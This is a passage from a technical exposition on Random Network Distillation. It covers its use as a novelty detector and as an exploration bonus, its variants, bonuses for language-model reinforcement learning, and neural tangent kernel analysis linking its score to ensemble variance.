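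The distance depends on the target as well as the predictor. In the linear example, the trained predictor's value at $(10,0)$ equals twice the target's value at $(1,0)$ plus four times its value at $(2,0)$. This sum matches the target's value at $(10,0)$ because the target is linear, and it would not match if the target bent somewhere between 2 and 10. Jeong and colleagues describe very wide networks in the same way. The predictor determines how to combine the known target values, and the target determines how closely any such combination can match its value at a new input. Their formula leaves out the predictor's initial output, an omission that would halve the scores in the linear example.

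Jeong and colleagues also give a possible criterion for a novelty score. The score should stay below one level within some radius $r_{\text{in}}$ of any training point, and above a higher level beyond a larger radius $r_{\text{out}}$ from every training point. The linear pair fails this test for any choice of radii, because its score is zero at points arbitrarily far out on the first axis. They treat the criterion as a diagnostic and do not claim that RND guarantees it. A non-linear pair can also fail it, as their experiment with the empty circle showed.

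### The number of outputs

The encoders' weights are random, so redrawing them would change the score of a given input. Adding outputs reduces this variation. In the linear example, the error of output $j$ at a fixed input is a normal variable $e_j$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2=2x_2^2$, and the $K$ errors are independent. The score is the average of their squares, $s=\frac1K\sum_j e_j^2$.

For a normal variable, $\mathbb{E}[e_j^2]=\sigma^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[e_j^4]=3\sigma^4$, so the variance of $e_j^2$ is $3\sigma^4-\sigma^4=2\sigma^4$. Averaging $K$ independent terms divides this by $K$. The relative spread, meaning the standard deviation over random initialisations divided by the mean, is then

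$$\frac{\sqrt{2\sigma^4/K}}{\sigma^2}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}} .$$

The relative standard deviation of the squared distance is 0.5 for $K=8$ outputs and 0.0625 for $K=512$. Quadrupling the number of outputs halves it. For the plain distance it is about half as large, roughly 0.25 for $K=8$, because taking a square root halves small relative changes. The plain distance is no better as a detector, because it ranks inputs in the same order.

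The spread can cause ranking errors. Suppose a third coordinate is also always zero in the benign data, and consider two inputs, the first with expected score 2 because of its second coordinate and the second with expected score 4 because of its third. Their errors are independent. With one output, the first input wrongly scores higher in 39% of random initialisations. This falls to 17% with eight outputs and practically to zero with 512. With one unlearned direction, as in the original example, the same random weights determine every score, so the ranking is right for any $K$.

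Zanger and colleagues prove that the outputs of a very wide network are also independent, even though they share their hidden layers, and that the mean square follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. Its relative standard deviation is therefore the same $\sqrt{2/K}$. They attribute the independence to the infinite-width setting. In a network of ordinary width, the shared layers can make the errors of different outputs vary together. If they do, 512 outputs would reduce the variation in the score less than the formula suggests.

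Jeong and colleagues checked the effect on 150 points arranged in two interlocking crescents. They replaced the target network with random cosine waves and compared the score from a limited number of outputs with the value their theory gives for infinitely many. Across a grid of 484 test locations, the correlation was about 0.65 with 4 outputs and 0.97 with 64. It reached 0.993 with 256 outputs and 64 units in each of the predictor's hidden layers. Hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units gave nearly the same results, though the test used only two-dimensional inputs.

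Using more than 32 outputs improved performance little on three simulated locomotion tasks with prerecorded data. Average performance was 86.7 with 32 outputs, 86.0 with 64 and 87.7 with 128, and on most of the tasks the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Adding outputs takes fairly little extra compute because it enlarges only the last layer. Each encoder in one of Jeong and colleagues' configurations has two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 64 outputs, for 8,512 parameters in all. With 512 outputs, it would have 37,632. But adding outputs doesn't correct an error in the expected score itself. In the linear example, the input $(10,0)$ scores zero with any number of outputs.

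### Distances measured directly in a feature space

A simpler detector, with no prediction task, passes each observation through a feature extractor $\phi$, often a network trained for another purpose, and measures how far the resulting vector lies from those of the benign data. RND can also take these features as input, as it does in Römer and colleagues' work, so the choice of features is separate from the choice of score.

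The nearest-neighbour distance is $\min_i\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert_2$, taken over all benign observations $x_i$. It needs no training, but every observation must be stored. For 100,000 observations with 512 features each, that is 51.2 million numbers, and a straightforward search reads all of them for every new input. Using this distance as a novelty score assumes that Euclidean distance between features reflects the differences that matter. A single anomaly in the benign data immediately makes everything close to it look normal, whereas RND's predictor learns rare examples slowly.

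To save memory, one can group the benign vectors into clusters and keep only the centres. With 64 centres, the store shrinks to 32,768 numbers. The score is the distance to the nearest centre. This works well if the normal data form compact, roughly round groups of similar size and the designer has chosen a sensible number of clusters. Xu and colleagues include one such method, PCA-kmeans, among the baselines in their robot tests. It is named after principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

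Dropping the other directions can hide novel points. If principal component analysis kept one direction of the two-point data above, it would keep the first axis, and $(1,1)$ would become indistinguishable from the training point $(1,0)$. RND gives $(1,1)$ a high score because the benign data do not vary in the direction that the analysis discards.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the shape of the data into account:

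$$d_M(x)=\sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu)} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the benign features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. Along any one direction, it counts standard deviations from the mean. It stores about 263,000 numbers for 512 features and assumes that one ellipsoid describes the normal data well. If there are two separate normal behaviours, the empty region between them may score lower than either. It also breaks down when some direction has no variance, because $\Sigma$ then has no inverse, and the usual repair is to add a small constant to the diagonal.

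The scores of the three test inputs show how much the methods can disagree. Here the features are the raw coordinates, the single cluster centre is $(1.5,0)$, and the Mahalanobis distance uses the population covariance with 0.01 added to its diagonal.

| Input | Nearest neighbour | Cluster centre | Mahalanobis | RND, expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.12 | 10.0 | 2 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
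| (10, 0) | 8.0 | 8.5 | 16.7 | 0 |

All the direct distances rank $(10,0)$ as the most unusual input, while linear RND gives it a score of zero, meaning perfectly normal. Which result is better depends on the application. If the first coordinate is the brightness of a scene and the robot copes with any brightness, a score of zero is appropriate. If it is the force on a gripper, missing a value five times the largest one in training could be dangerous. Simple limits on such quantities, used alongside the learned score, are a practical safeguard.

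For 512 features, two RND encoders with two hidden layers of 512 units and 512 outputs store about 1.6 million numbers in total, regardless of the number of benign observations. A nearest-neighbour detector stores far more than this for 100,000 observations, but less for fewer than about 3,000. A cluster or Mahalanobis detector also stores less. When the definition of normal changes, RND has to be retrained, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector only needs examples added or deleted. A nearest-neighbour detector can also show an operator the most similar benign observation, which helps in judging an alarm.

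RND makes no explicit assumption about the shape of the normal data, but its architecture and random weights carry implicit assumptions that are harder to inspect. Reviewing earlier work, Xu and colleagues write that distance-based methods perform less well than other approaches. They also write that detectors based on random networks have outperformed deep ensembles but can be sensitive to the design of the network. Pasarkar and Dieng show that a detector can use features without modelling their density. Their score measures how much a new input increases the diversity of the benign features, and they report state-of-the-art results on several image classification benchmarks.

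## The distance as an exploration bonus

An exploring agent's predictor never finishes training. After each action, the agent receives the squared L2 distance at the observation it has just reached,

$$i_t=\lVert \hat f(x_{t+1};\theta_t)-f(x_{t+1})\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the predictor's weights at that moment. The predictor later trains on the same observation, so the agent earns less when it returns to a similar place.

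### A reward that fades

Suppose each visit to a state triggers one training step, which shrinks the predictor's error there by 10%. The squared distance then falls to 81% of its previous value with each visit, and after 20 visits it is at 1.5% of its original value. A count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ would be at 22%. Real predictors usually learn more slowly. They also share weights between states, so a visit to one room lowers the bonus in rooms that look like it.

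Burda and colleagues describe these short-lived rewards as stepping stones to nearby novel states. The agent has to learn to reach a new state before the bonus there fades, because other novel states tend to lie just beyond it.

In a monitor, the same fading would be a defect. If a robot got stuck in a dangerous position and its predictor kept training on ten observations a second, the squared distance in the example above would drop to 1.5% of its initial value within two seconds, and the alarm would stop. The operator therefore freezes the predictor after training, so that an unfamiliar observation gets the same distance the hundredth time as the first.

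Freezing the predictor also makes some errors permanent. During exploration, if the bonus is too high somewhere, the agent goes there, the predictor trains on what it finds, and the bonus drops. A frozen monitor that gives a normal observation a high score will give it the same high score every time. So RND's success in exploration is only indirect evidence that it makes a good detector.

### Two kinds of future reward

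Burda and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It relies on an estimate of value, the sum of future rewards the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less. They kept one estimate for the game's score and another for the normalised bonus, and added the two:

$$V=V_E+V_I .$$

Separating the two rewards lets them follow different rules when the agent dies. Future score has to stop counting at "game over", or the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. Future bonuses should still count, because an unexplored room is still there in the next game. If they didn't, the agent would become too cautious to attempt a risky jump towards a new room.

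The two estimates also discount the future differently, by a factor of 0.999 per step for the score and 0.99 for the bonus. A point of score 100 steps away therefore counts for about 0.90 of an immediate one, and a bonus at the same distance for about 0.37. Raising the score's factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but raising the bonus's factor as well made them worse. When both rewards stopped at "game over", using two estimates was no better than using one.

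### The Atari experiments of 2018

Burda and colleagues tested RND on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. In most runs, 128 copies of a game produced 1.97 billion frames in total. The table gives mean scores at the end of training. "Dynamics error" differs from RND only in its bonus, which rewards errors in predicting random features of the next observation.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Dynamics error | Average human |
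|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference in three of the six games. The result on *Montezuma's Revenge* drew the most attention because earlier programs had beaten the average human there only by using expert demonstrations or the game's internal state. The dynamics-error agent did badly in that game because of the noisy-TV trap described earlier, which kept it moving back and forth between two rooms. In *Pitfall!*, no agent found any positive reward.

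An agent can score about 2,500 on *Montezuma's Revenge* without special exploration, since even an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps. Agents trained on the bonus alone, without the game's score, are a better test of the bonus. They consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21 in a single run.

When Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten new random seeds, the scores differed greatly from the earlier average over five. They suspect that early all-or-nothing choices, such as going left or right from the first room, largely determine the outcome. More copies of the game helped, and agents with a memory and 1,024 copies reached a mean score of 10,070. In a longer run with 32 copies, one agent visited all 24 rooms and completed the level once.

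Within a single episode, the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. Once the agents had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept taking risks, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The distance measures how rare an event is, whether or not the event helps the agent.

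*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* reports that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that coordinate decisions over a long time. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent must save keys for them by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening the easier doors brings an immediate reward, and the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh it. The agent only rarely happened on the right strategy.

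### Uneven at first, uninformative later

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, criticise the bonus at the start and end of training. Before the agent has seen anything, every state is equally new and should get the same bonus, but RND's bonuses differ from state to state. After long training, the bonus should reflect how often the agent has visited each state, but RND's bonuses are too small and too similar to distinguish fairly common states from very common ones.

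The linear example from the discussion of the L2 distance illustrates the first complaint. Before training, the expected mean square at an input $x$ is $2\lVert x\rVert_2^2$, which is 2 at $(1,0)$ and 200 at $(10,0)$. The agent has seen neither input, but the bonus at the second is a hundred times as large. Monitors have part of this problem too. The initial differences remain wherever the benign data leave the predictor untrained, so two equally unfamiliar inputs can get very different scores.

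The second complaint follows from the fading. With the 10% shrinkage used earlier, a state's bonus after 100 visits is less than a billionth of its initial value, so an agent can't use the difference between it and the even smaller bonus after 200 visits. A $1/\sqrt n$ bonus would still be 0.10 after 100 visits and 0.07 after 200.

### Distributional RND

Distributional RND, the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, uses $N$ fixed random targets $f_1,\dots,f_N$ but only one predictor. Each time an observation $x$ comes up in training, the program picks one target at random and trains the predictor on that target's output. The predictor cannot match labels that keep changing, so under squared error its best answer after $n$ occurrences of $x$ is the average of the $n$ labels drawn.

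This average carries information about $n$. For one output, write $\mu(x)$ for the mean of the $N$ target values and $B_2(x)$ for the mean of their squares. The average of $n$ random draws has mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $(B_2(x)-\mu(x)^2)/n$, so the statistic

$$y(x)=\frac{\hat f(x)^2-\mu(x)^2}{B_2(x)-\mu(x)^2}$$

has an expected value of exactly $1/n$ if the predictor has learned the average perfectly. The full bonus combines this count estimate with an ordinary squared distance to the mean target:

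$$b(x)=\alpha\lVert \hat f(x)-\mu(x)\rVert_2^2+(1-\alpha)\sqrt{y(x)} .$$

Yang and colleagues used ten targets and $\alpha=0.9$. Despite its small weight, the count term dominates late in training because the distance term shrinks much faster and ends up about a hundred times smaller. With one target and $\alpha=1$, the method is ordinary RND.

Averaging the targets makes the initial bonus only partly more even. Yang and colleagues prove that in a linear model, averaging $N$ targets reduces the factor 2 in $2\lVert x\rVert_2^2$ to $1+1/N$. With ten targets, the expected values in the example fall from 2 and 200 to 1.1 and 110, so their ratio is still a hundred to one. The rest of the unevenness comes from the predictor's own random starting output, which extra targets don't affect.

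Yang and colleagues compared the bonuses with the ideal ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen datasets. Before training, the divergence from a uniform bonus was 0.038 for RND and 0.007 for Distributional RND. After training, the divergence from $1/\sqrt n$ was 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for Distributional RND, though both figures had a spread of about 0.04. In five runs each on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Gravitar* and *Venture*, Distributional RND learned faster than RND and reached higher final scores. It also did better on most simulated robot-hand tasks, but not significantly better on the simplest one, turning a pen.

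The count estimate is unreliable. Suppose two targets have outputs 1 and 3, so that $\mu=2$ and $B_2-\mu^2=1$. After a single visit, the predictor's output is 1 or 3, and $y$ is $-3$ or $5$. The average is 1, as it should be in theory, but neither value is close to 1, and the negative one has no real square root. Any implementation has to clip such values or average over many outputs.

### Random Distribution Distillation

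*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, from 2025, replaces the set of targets with a single noisy one. For each visit to a state $s$, the training label is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The count estimate for one output is

$$z_n(s)=\frac{(\hat f(s)-\mu(s))^2}{\sigma^2} ,$$

which also has an expected value of $1/n$ but can never be negative. In the example with outputs 1 and 3, it equals exactly 1 after one visit, whichever label came up.

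*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* proves that $z_n$ varies less than $y$ when the labels are normal. The gap can be large. For a perfectly trained predictor, the variances are

$$\operatorname{Var}(z_n)=\frac{2}{n^2},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(y)=\frac{2}{n^2}+\frac{4\mu^2}{n\sigma^2} .$$

With $\mu=\sigma=1$ and 100 visits, both statistics should be near 0.01. The standard deviation of $z_n$ is 0.014, while that of $y$ is 0.2, twenty times the quantity $y$ estimates. Averaging over 256 independent outputs would divide both standard deviations by 16.

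With a fixed $\sigma$, the method's bonus for $d$ outputs is simply

$$b(s)=\frac1d\lVert \hat f(s)-\mu(s)\rVert_2^2 .$$

This resembles RND's mean square and becomes identical to it as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Otherwise, noise in the training labels keeps the bonus from vanishing too fast. The paper bounds the bonus by a count term proportional to $\sigma^2/n$ plus the gap between the current predictor and the ideal one. Its proof applies the triangle inequality to squared distances but omits the extra factor of 2 that both terms generally need. Even when corrected, this is only an upper bound, so it limits the bonus for well-visited states but does not guarantee a large one for rare states.

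Both methods assume that the predictor's output at a state is the average of all the labels it has received there, but a network trained with a constant learning rate gives more weight to recent labels. If each visit moves the output a tenth of the way to the new label, the variance levels off at $0.1/1.9\approx 0.053$ times $\sigma^2$, and the estimated count stops rising at about 19. The limitation stated in the paper is a different one. The method also assumes that the target distributions of different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states.

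In the paper's experiments, Random Distribution Distillation scored 8,238.5 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, against 6,828.5 for Distributional RND and 5,494.3 for RND. On *Gravitar*, Distributional RND scored highest at 3,875.2, followed by Random Distribution Distillation at 3,342.1 and RND at 3,129.8. A bonus can also lower the score. On *Breakout*, where rewards are frequent, plain PPO scored 78.8 and PPO with RND scored 53.8, although Random Distribution Distillation reached 108.8.

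These comparisons need some caution. The baselines were evidently much weaker than the original ones, perhaps because of shorter training or different settings. PPO without a bonus scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 98.8 on *Gravitar*, whereas Burda and colleagues had reported 2,497 and 3,426. The winning score on *Montezuma's Revenge* is about what RND achieved in 2018 (8,152). The results table also lists a standard error of 0.0 for both RND and Distributional RND on that game, which is hard to reconcile with five runs from different seeds.

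### RND bonuses in 2025 and 2026

Despite these proposals, researchers still use plain RND, often as a baseline. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds another random-feature bonus into the 2018 training set-up and compares it with RND over 32 seeds, which gives a more reliable comparison than the usual five. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for teams of agents, applies RND to the state of the whole battlefield and, like the original, evaluates the game reward and the bonus separately before adding them.

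Some algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. Because the bonus fades during training, a stored bonus may be far too high by the time it is reused. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this in its RND baseline by recomputing the bonus with the current predictor whenever the algorithm draws an old observation. In *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026), RND supplies the reward only at the start of training, and another exploration signal then gradually replaces it.

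*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) attributes the simple version's strong performance to the value estimate, which adds up the novelty the agent can expect to meet later, so the agent will pass through familiar states to reach it. According to the same paper, small choices in the random target and the training procedure can matter a great deal.

RND has also been applied to drug discovery. *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery* (2025) adds the squared distance, multiplied by a weight, to the reward of a model that generates molecules. Unlike diversity filters, RND does not need a list of the molecules generated earlier.

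### Bonuses for language models

When a language model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question, a program checks the final results, and training makes the successful answers more likely. A novelty bonus could reward unusual lines of reasoning. *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that applying RND after every token (a word or word fragment) severely damaged performance. Five answers of 253 to 701 tokens produce 2,434 partial texts for the predictor to learn. Every answer contains short partial texts, but only the longer answers contain long ones, so the predictor learns the short ones better and the bonus favours longer answers.

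They instead compute one squared distance per complete answer, divide it by a moving standard deviation, and add it only to incorrect answers, after the training algorithm has compared the answers with one another. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 plus a bonus of 1.5. Their average is 1.25, so a method that rewards answers above the average would push the model away from the correct one. Comparing the answers before adding the bonus gives the correct answer +1 and the wrong one −1, and the bonus then raises the wrong one to +0.5. Training no longer discourages the correct answer, although a bonus this large still encourages the wrong one.

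With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a spread of about one point on each figure. On Countdown-34, an arithmetic puzzle, it rose from 67.1% to 71.3%. Gao and colleagues' encoders have a single output, which makes the score noisy. By the formula for the linear example, its relative spread over random initialisations would be $\sqrt2$, or about 140%.

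Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, do the reverse and reward novelty only in correct answers. They report that giving the bonus to all answers made training unstable, because a model can get it by producing novel garbage. Their encoders take as input the language model's activations at three depths, averaged over the answer. Because the language model changes during training, the same text later produces different activations, so the bonus reflects changes in the model as well as new reasoning.

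Adding this bonus directly to a strong training method did not improve accuracy in mathematics. The model averaged 43.4% on five benchmarks before this training, 45.6% after training without the bonus, and 45.1% with it. The bonus made the answers more varied, but scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell below their levels before training. Punjwani and Goldblum call the drops modest and argue that a reward for mathematics cannot detect or repair damage elsewhere in the model.

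They keep the bonus away from the model they intend to use. A separate copy explores with the RND bonus, and a filter keeps only its shortest correct answer to each problem, up to 500 answers per round. A second copy learns from those answers and then trains without any bonus. Over several rounds, with the same number of reinforcement learning updates, this reached 51.8% without the damage to general abilities. RND was not essential to the gain. Replacing it with a nearest-neighbour bonus or one based on the spread of the features lowered the score by at most 1.6 points, and both versions still beat training without exploration. *ExTra* (2026) also avoids a novelty network by using the cosine distance between sentence embeddings, which needs no extra training.

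## What the distance equals when the networks are very wide

The expected score has an exact formula for linear encoders and for encoders with infinitely wide hidden layers, but not for other encoders of ordinary size. In the infinite-width limit, half the mean squared distance behaves like the variance of an ensemble's predictions for an input, where the ensemble's networks are initialised separately and trained on the same labelled data. These predictions tend to be similar near the training data and differ elsewhere, so practitioners use their variance to measure epistemic uncertainty. However, this requires training every network in the ensemble.

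### Random functions as priors

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might be true, and updates it on data to get a posterior. The spread of the posterior at an input measures epistemic uncertainty there. Exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable for neural networks, so ensembles are a common substitute.

The members of an ordinary ensemble can agree even on inputs far from their training data, which makes their predictions look more certain than they should. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) considers an agent that has never received a reward. All its training labels are zero, so every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. The paper's remedy is to give each member $k$ a fixed random network $p_k$ alongside its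 trained network $f_k$. The member's prediction is the sum $f_k(x)+p_k(x)$, and training adjusts only $f_k$. On the training data, $f_k$ learns to make up the difference between $p_k$ and the label. Elsewhere $f_k$ usually doesn't compensate for $p_k$, so the members disagree.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, they prove that a version of this procedure is exact. Suppose the labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior gives each weight a variance of $\lambda$. Draw weights $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, add fresh noise to each label to get $\tilde y_i$, and compute

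$$\tilde\theta+\arg\min_\theta\left[\sum_i\bigl(\tilde y_i-(\tilde\theta+\theta)^\top x_i\bigr)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2\right].$$

The result is a random draw from the true posterior. For example, take a single weight with prior mean 0, one training example with $x=1$ and $y=1$, and $\sigma^2=\lambda=1$. The formula gives $(\tilde y+\tilde\theta)/2$, which has mean 0.5 and variance $(1+1)/4=0.5$, as does the posterior. Osband and colleagues do not prove this for deep networks and treat the linear result as a sanity check.

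Burda and colleagues obtain a special case close to RND by setting every label to zero and dropping the noise and the penalty on $\theta$. Training then minimises $\sum_i(f_\theta(x_i)+f_{\tilde\theta}(x_i))^2$, so the trainable network has to reproduce $-f_{\tilde\theta}$ on the training data. If the output weights come from a distribution symmetric around zero, $-f_{\tilde\theta}$ is just another random network, and the task is the same as RND's. Each output of the two encoders corresponds to one member of an ensemble with shared hidden layers. The mean squared error over the outputs estimates the ensemble's variance if the ensemble's average prediction is right. RND's distance can therefore measure uncertainty in predicting the constant zero.

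In a linear Gaussian model, the posterior variance depends on the training inputs and not on their labels. If the label in the example above changes from 1 to 5, the posterior mean moves from 0.5 to 2.5 while the variance stays at 0.5. A method that uses zeros as labels can therefore measure the uncertainty for any other labels at the same inputs, which makes it useful to a monitor even though the zeros are already known. In 2018, applying this reasoning to deep networks was still only an analogy.

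### A score that errs on the high side

In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) show that uncertainty estimates from random priors are conservative, meaning they never underestimate the posterior uncertainty a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm would obtain, and that they converge to zero as data accumulates.

A short argument explains why such estimates err on the high side, and it doesn't need wide networks. Suppose the target $f$ is a random draw from the prior, and the predictor's training uses only the values of $f$ at the benign inputs $X$. A Bayesian statistician with the same values would have a posterior mean $m(x)$ and a posterior variance $v(x)$ at a new input $x$. Whatever the predictor outputs there, its expected squared error, given those values and the predictor's starting weights, is

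$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]=v(x)+(\hat f(x)-m(x))^2\;\ge\;v(x).$$

The predictor uses no information that the statistician lacks, so its average error cannot be lower than the posterior mean's. If the prior is a Gaussian process, meaning that the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, then $v(x)$ does not depend on the labels, and the inequality also applies to a real task with the same inputs and noise-free labels. Noisy labels would leave the statistician less certain, so the random targets would need matching noise.

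In the linear example, the posterior variance is $x_2^2$ and RND's expected mean square is $2x_2^2$. The excess comes from the predictor's random starting weight on the second coordinate. Poor training or too small a predictor can add to the excess, but neither can lower the expected score below $v(x)$.

The inequality holds on average over random targets, but a single target can give a score below the posterior variance. In the linear example with one output, the squared error is less than $x_2^2$ in 52% of random initialisations. With 512 independent outputs, the mean squared error is almost never less than $x_2^2$.

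The guarantee also depends on the prior. A statistician who is sure that the function is linear has no uncertainty at $(10,0)$, so a score of zero there counts as conservative even if that input is dangerous. Jeong and colleagues' experiment with the empty circle does not contradict the guarantee, because if the expected score in the middle is low, the posterior variance under the same prior is at least as low.

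Ciosek and colleagues report that random priors outperformed deep ensembles on standard image tasks, in tests of calibration (how well the stated uncertainty matches actual errors) and out-of-distribution detection. The inequality gives only a lower bound on the score, so it does not predict this result. Deriving the score's exact value requires stronger assumptions.

### The neural tangent kernel

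When a network takes a small gradient step on one example, $x'$, its output at another input, $x$, also moves. For a network with a single output, the size of that movement is proportional to

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta),$$

the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If it is large, what the network learns at $x'$ carries over to $x$. If it is zero, a sufficiently small step on $x'$ leaves the output at $x$ unchanged.

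In an ordinary network, the kernel $\Theta$ depends on the random starting weights and changes during training, so the equations of learning have no general solution. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, $\Theta$ approaches a fixed function that does not depend on the random draw and stays the same throughout training. With so many weights, tiny changes to each are enough to change the output, and the output is effectively a linear function of those changes. This holds when the weights start as standard normal draws and each layer divides its sums by the square root of its number of inputs.

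The theory also uses a second kernel, $\kappa(x,x')$, the covariance between a random network's outputs at $x$ and at $x'$ before training. In the limit, these outputs form a Gaussian process. So $\kappa$ describes which functions the networks start from, and $\Theta$ describes how training at one input affects the output at another. For the linear encoders in the earlier example, the gradient at $x$ is $x$, and both kernels equal $x^\top x'$. In deeper networks, $\Theta$ equals $\kappa$ plus a contribution from the earlier layers.

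### From the initial error to the final one

Zanger and colleagues apply this theory to RND. Consider one output and write $e_t(x)$ for the predictor's output minus the target's at training time $t$. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the error changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}e_t(x)=-\Theta(x,X)\,e_t(X),$$

where $e_t(X)$ is the vector of errors at the training inputs. The equation is linear because $\Theta$ is constant. At the training inputs, its solution is $e_t(X)=\exp(-t\,\Theta_{XX})\,e_0(X)$, where $\Theta_{XX}$ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. The error there is a sum of patterns, the eigenvectors of $\Theta_{XX}$, and each decays at a rate set by its eigenvalue. After 100 units of time, a pattern with eigenvalue 1 has practically vanished, while one with eigenvalue 0.001 still has 90% of its initial size.

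If $\Theta_{XX}$ is invertible, the training errors all go to zero in the end. At a new input, the final error is

$$e_\infty(x)=e_0(x)-a(x)^\top e_0(X),\qquad a(x)=\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

The subtracted term estimates the initial error between the two encoders at $x$ by extrapolating from their initial errors on the benign data. RND's novelty signal is therefore the part of the initial error at $x$ that can't be predicted from the benign data this way.

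The linear example fits this formula. We use $(1,0)$ as the only training point, because $(2,0)$ adds no information and would make $\Theta_{XX}$ impossible to invert. Then $a(x)=x_1$, and subtracting $x_1e_0(1,0)$ from the initial error leaves only the term in $x_2$.

A ReLU encoder with one input, one hidden layer and no biases gives the same result as the two-weight example. Each hidden unit is active either for positive inputs or for negative ones, so the gradients at $1$ and $-2$ involve different weights and $\Theta(1,-2)=0$. Training on positive numbers therefore does not change the error at $-2$.

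The initial weights are the only source of randomness in $e_\infty(x)$. In the limit, both encoders start as independent Gaussian processes, so their difference is Gaussian, and so is any linear combination of its values. The final error is therefore Gaussian with mean zero. If the encoders have the same architecture, its variance is $2\Sigma(x)$, where

$$\Sigma(x)=\kappa(x,x)-2\,a(x)^\top\kappa(X,x)+a(x)^\top\kappa(X,X)\,a(x).$$

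The factor 2 is there because two independent random functions contribute to the error.

The formula implies that a predictor trained on a finite benign dataset cannot copy the target everywhere if $\kappa$ is strictly positive definite, meaning that a random network's outputs at some inputs never exactly determine its output at another. In that case $\Sigma(x)$ is positive at every input outside the training set, so the expected score there is never exactly zero, although it can be too small to be useful. A linear encoder does not satisfy this condition, which is why two independent training points were enough for a perfect copy in the plane.

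### Half the distance and an ensemble's variance

Now train an ordinary network from the same kind of random start on the same inputs, with labels $Y$ from some real task. By the same theory it converges to

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)-a(x)^\top\bigl(f_0(X)-Y\bigr).$$

The term containing $Y$ is identical for every member of an ensemble. The members differ only in $f_0(x)-a(x)^\top f_0(X)$, whose variance over random starts is $\Sigma(x)$. Hence

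$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\,e_\infty(x)^2\right]=\Sigma(x).$$

In the infinite-width limit, the score of an RND pair equals, on average, the variance of an ensemble trained on the same inputs for any regression task, even though the RND pair is trained without labels.

The paper's Corollary 3.2 omits the factor $\tfrac12$, although the proof sketch below it divides by two, and Theorem 3.4, which covers several outputs, includes the factor. The linear example shows that the factor is needed. At $(1,1)$, the members of a linear ensemble agree on the first weight after training and keep their initial second weights, which have variance 1. The ensemble variance is therefore 1, while RND's expected mean square is 2. Without the factor, the square root of the score would overstate the standard deviation by 41%.

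With $K$ outputs, Theorem 3.4 goes beyond averages. At any input,

$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}e_i(x)^2\;\overset{D}{=}\;\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\bigl(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $f_1,\dots,f_{K+1}$ are separately initialised and trained networks, $\bar f$ is their average, and the symbol means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Both follow the scaled chi-squared distribution described earlier, with mean $\Sigma(x)$. The ensemble needs one more network than RND has outputs because it has to estimate its own mean from its members, which uses up one degree of freedom. RND's errors have a known mean of zero.

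An RND pair with 512 outputs thus matches an ensemble of 513 networks. The earlier formula gives a relative spread of about 6% for this pair and 71% for an ensemble of five networks ($K=4$). RND also trains one network instead of five.

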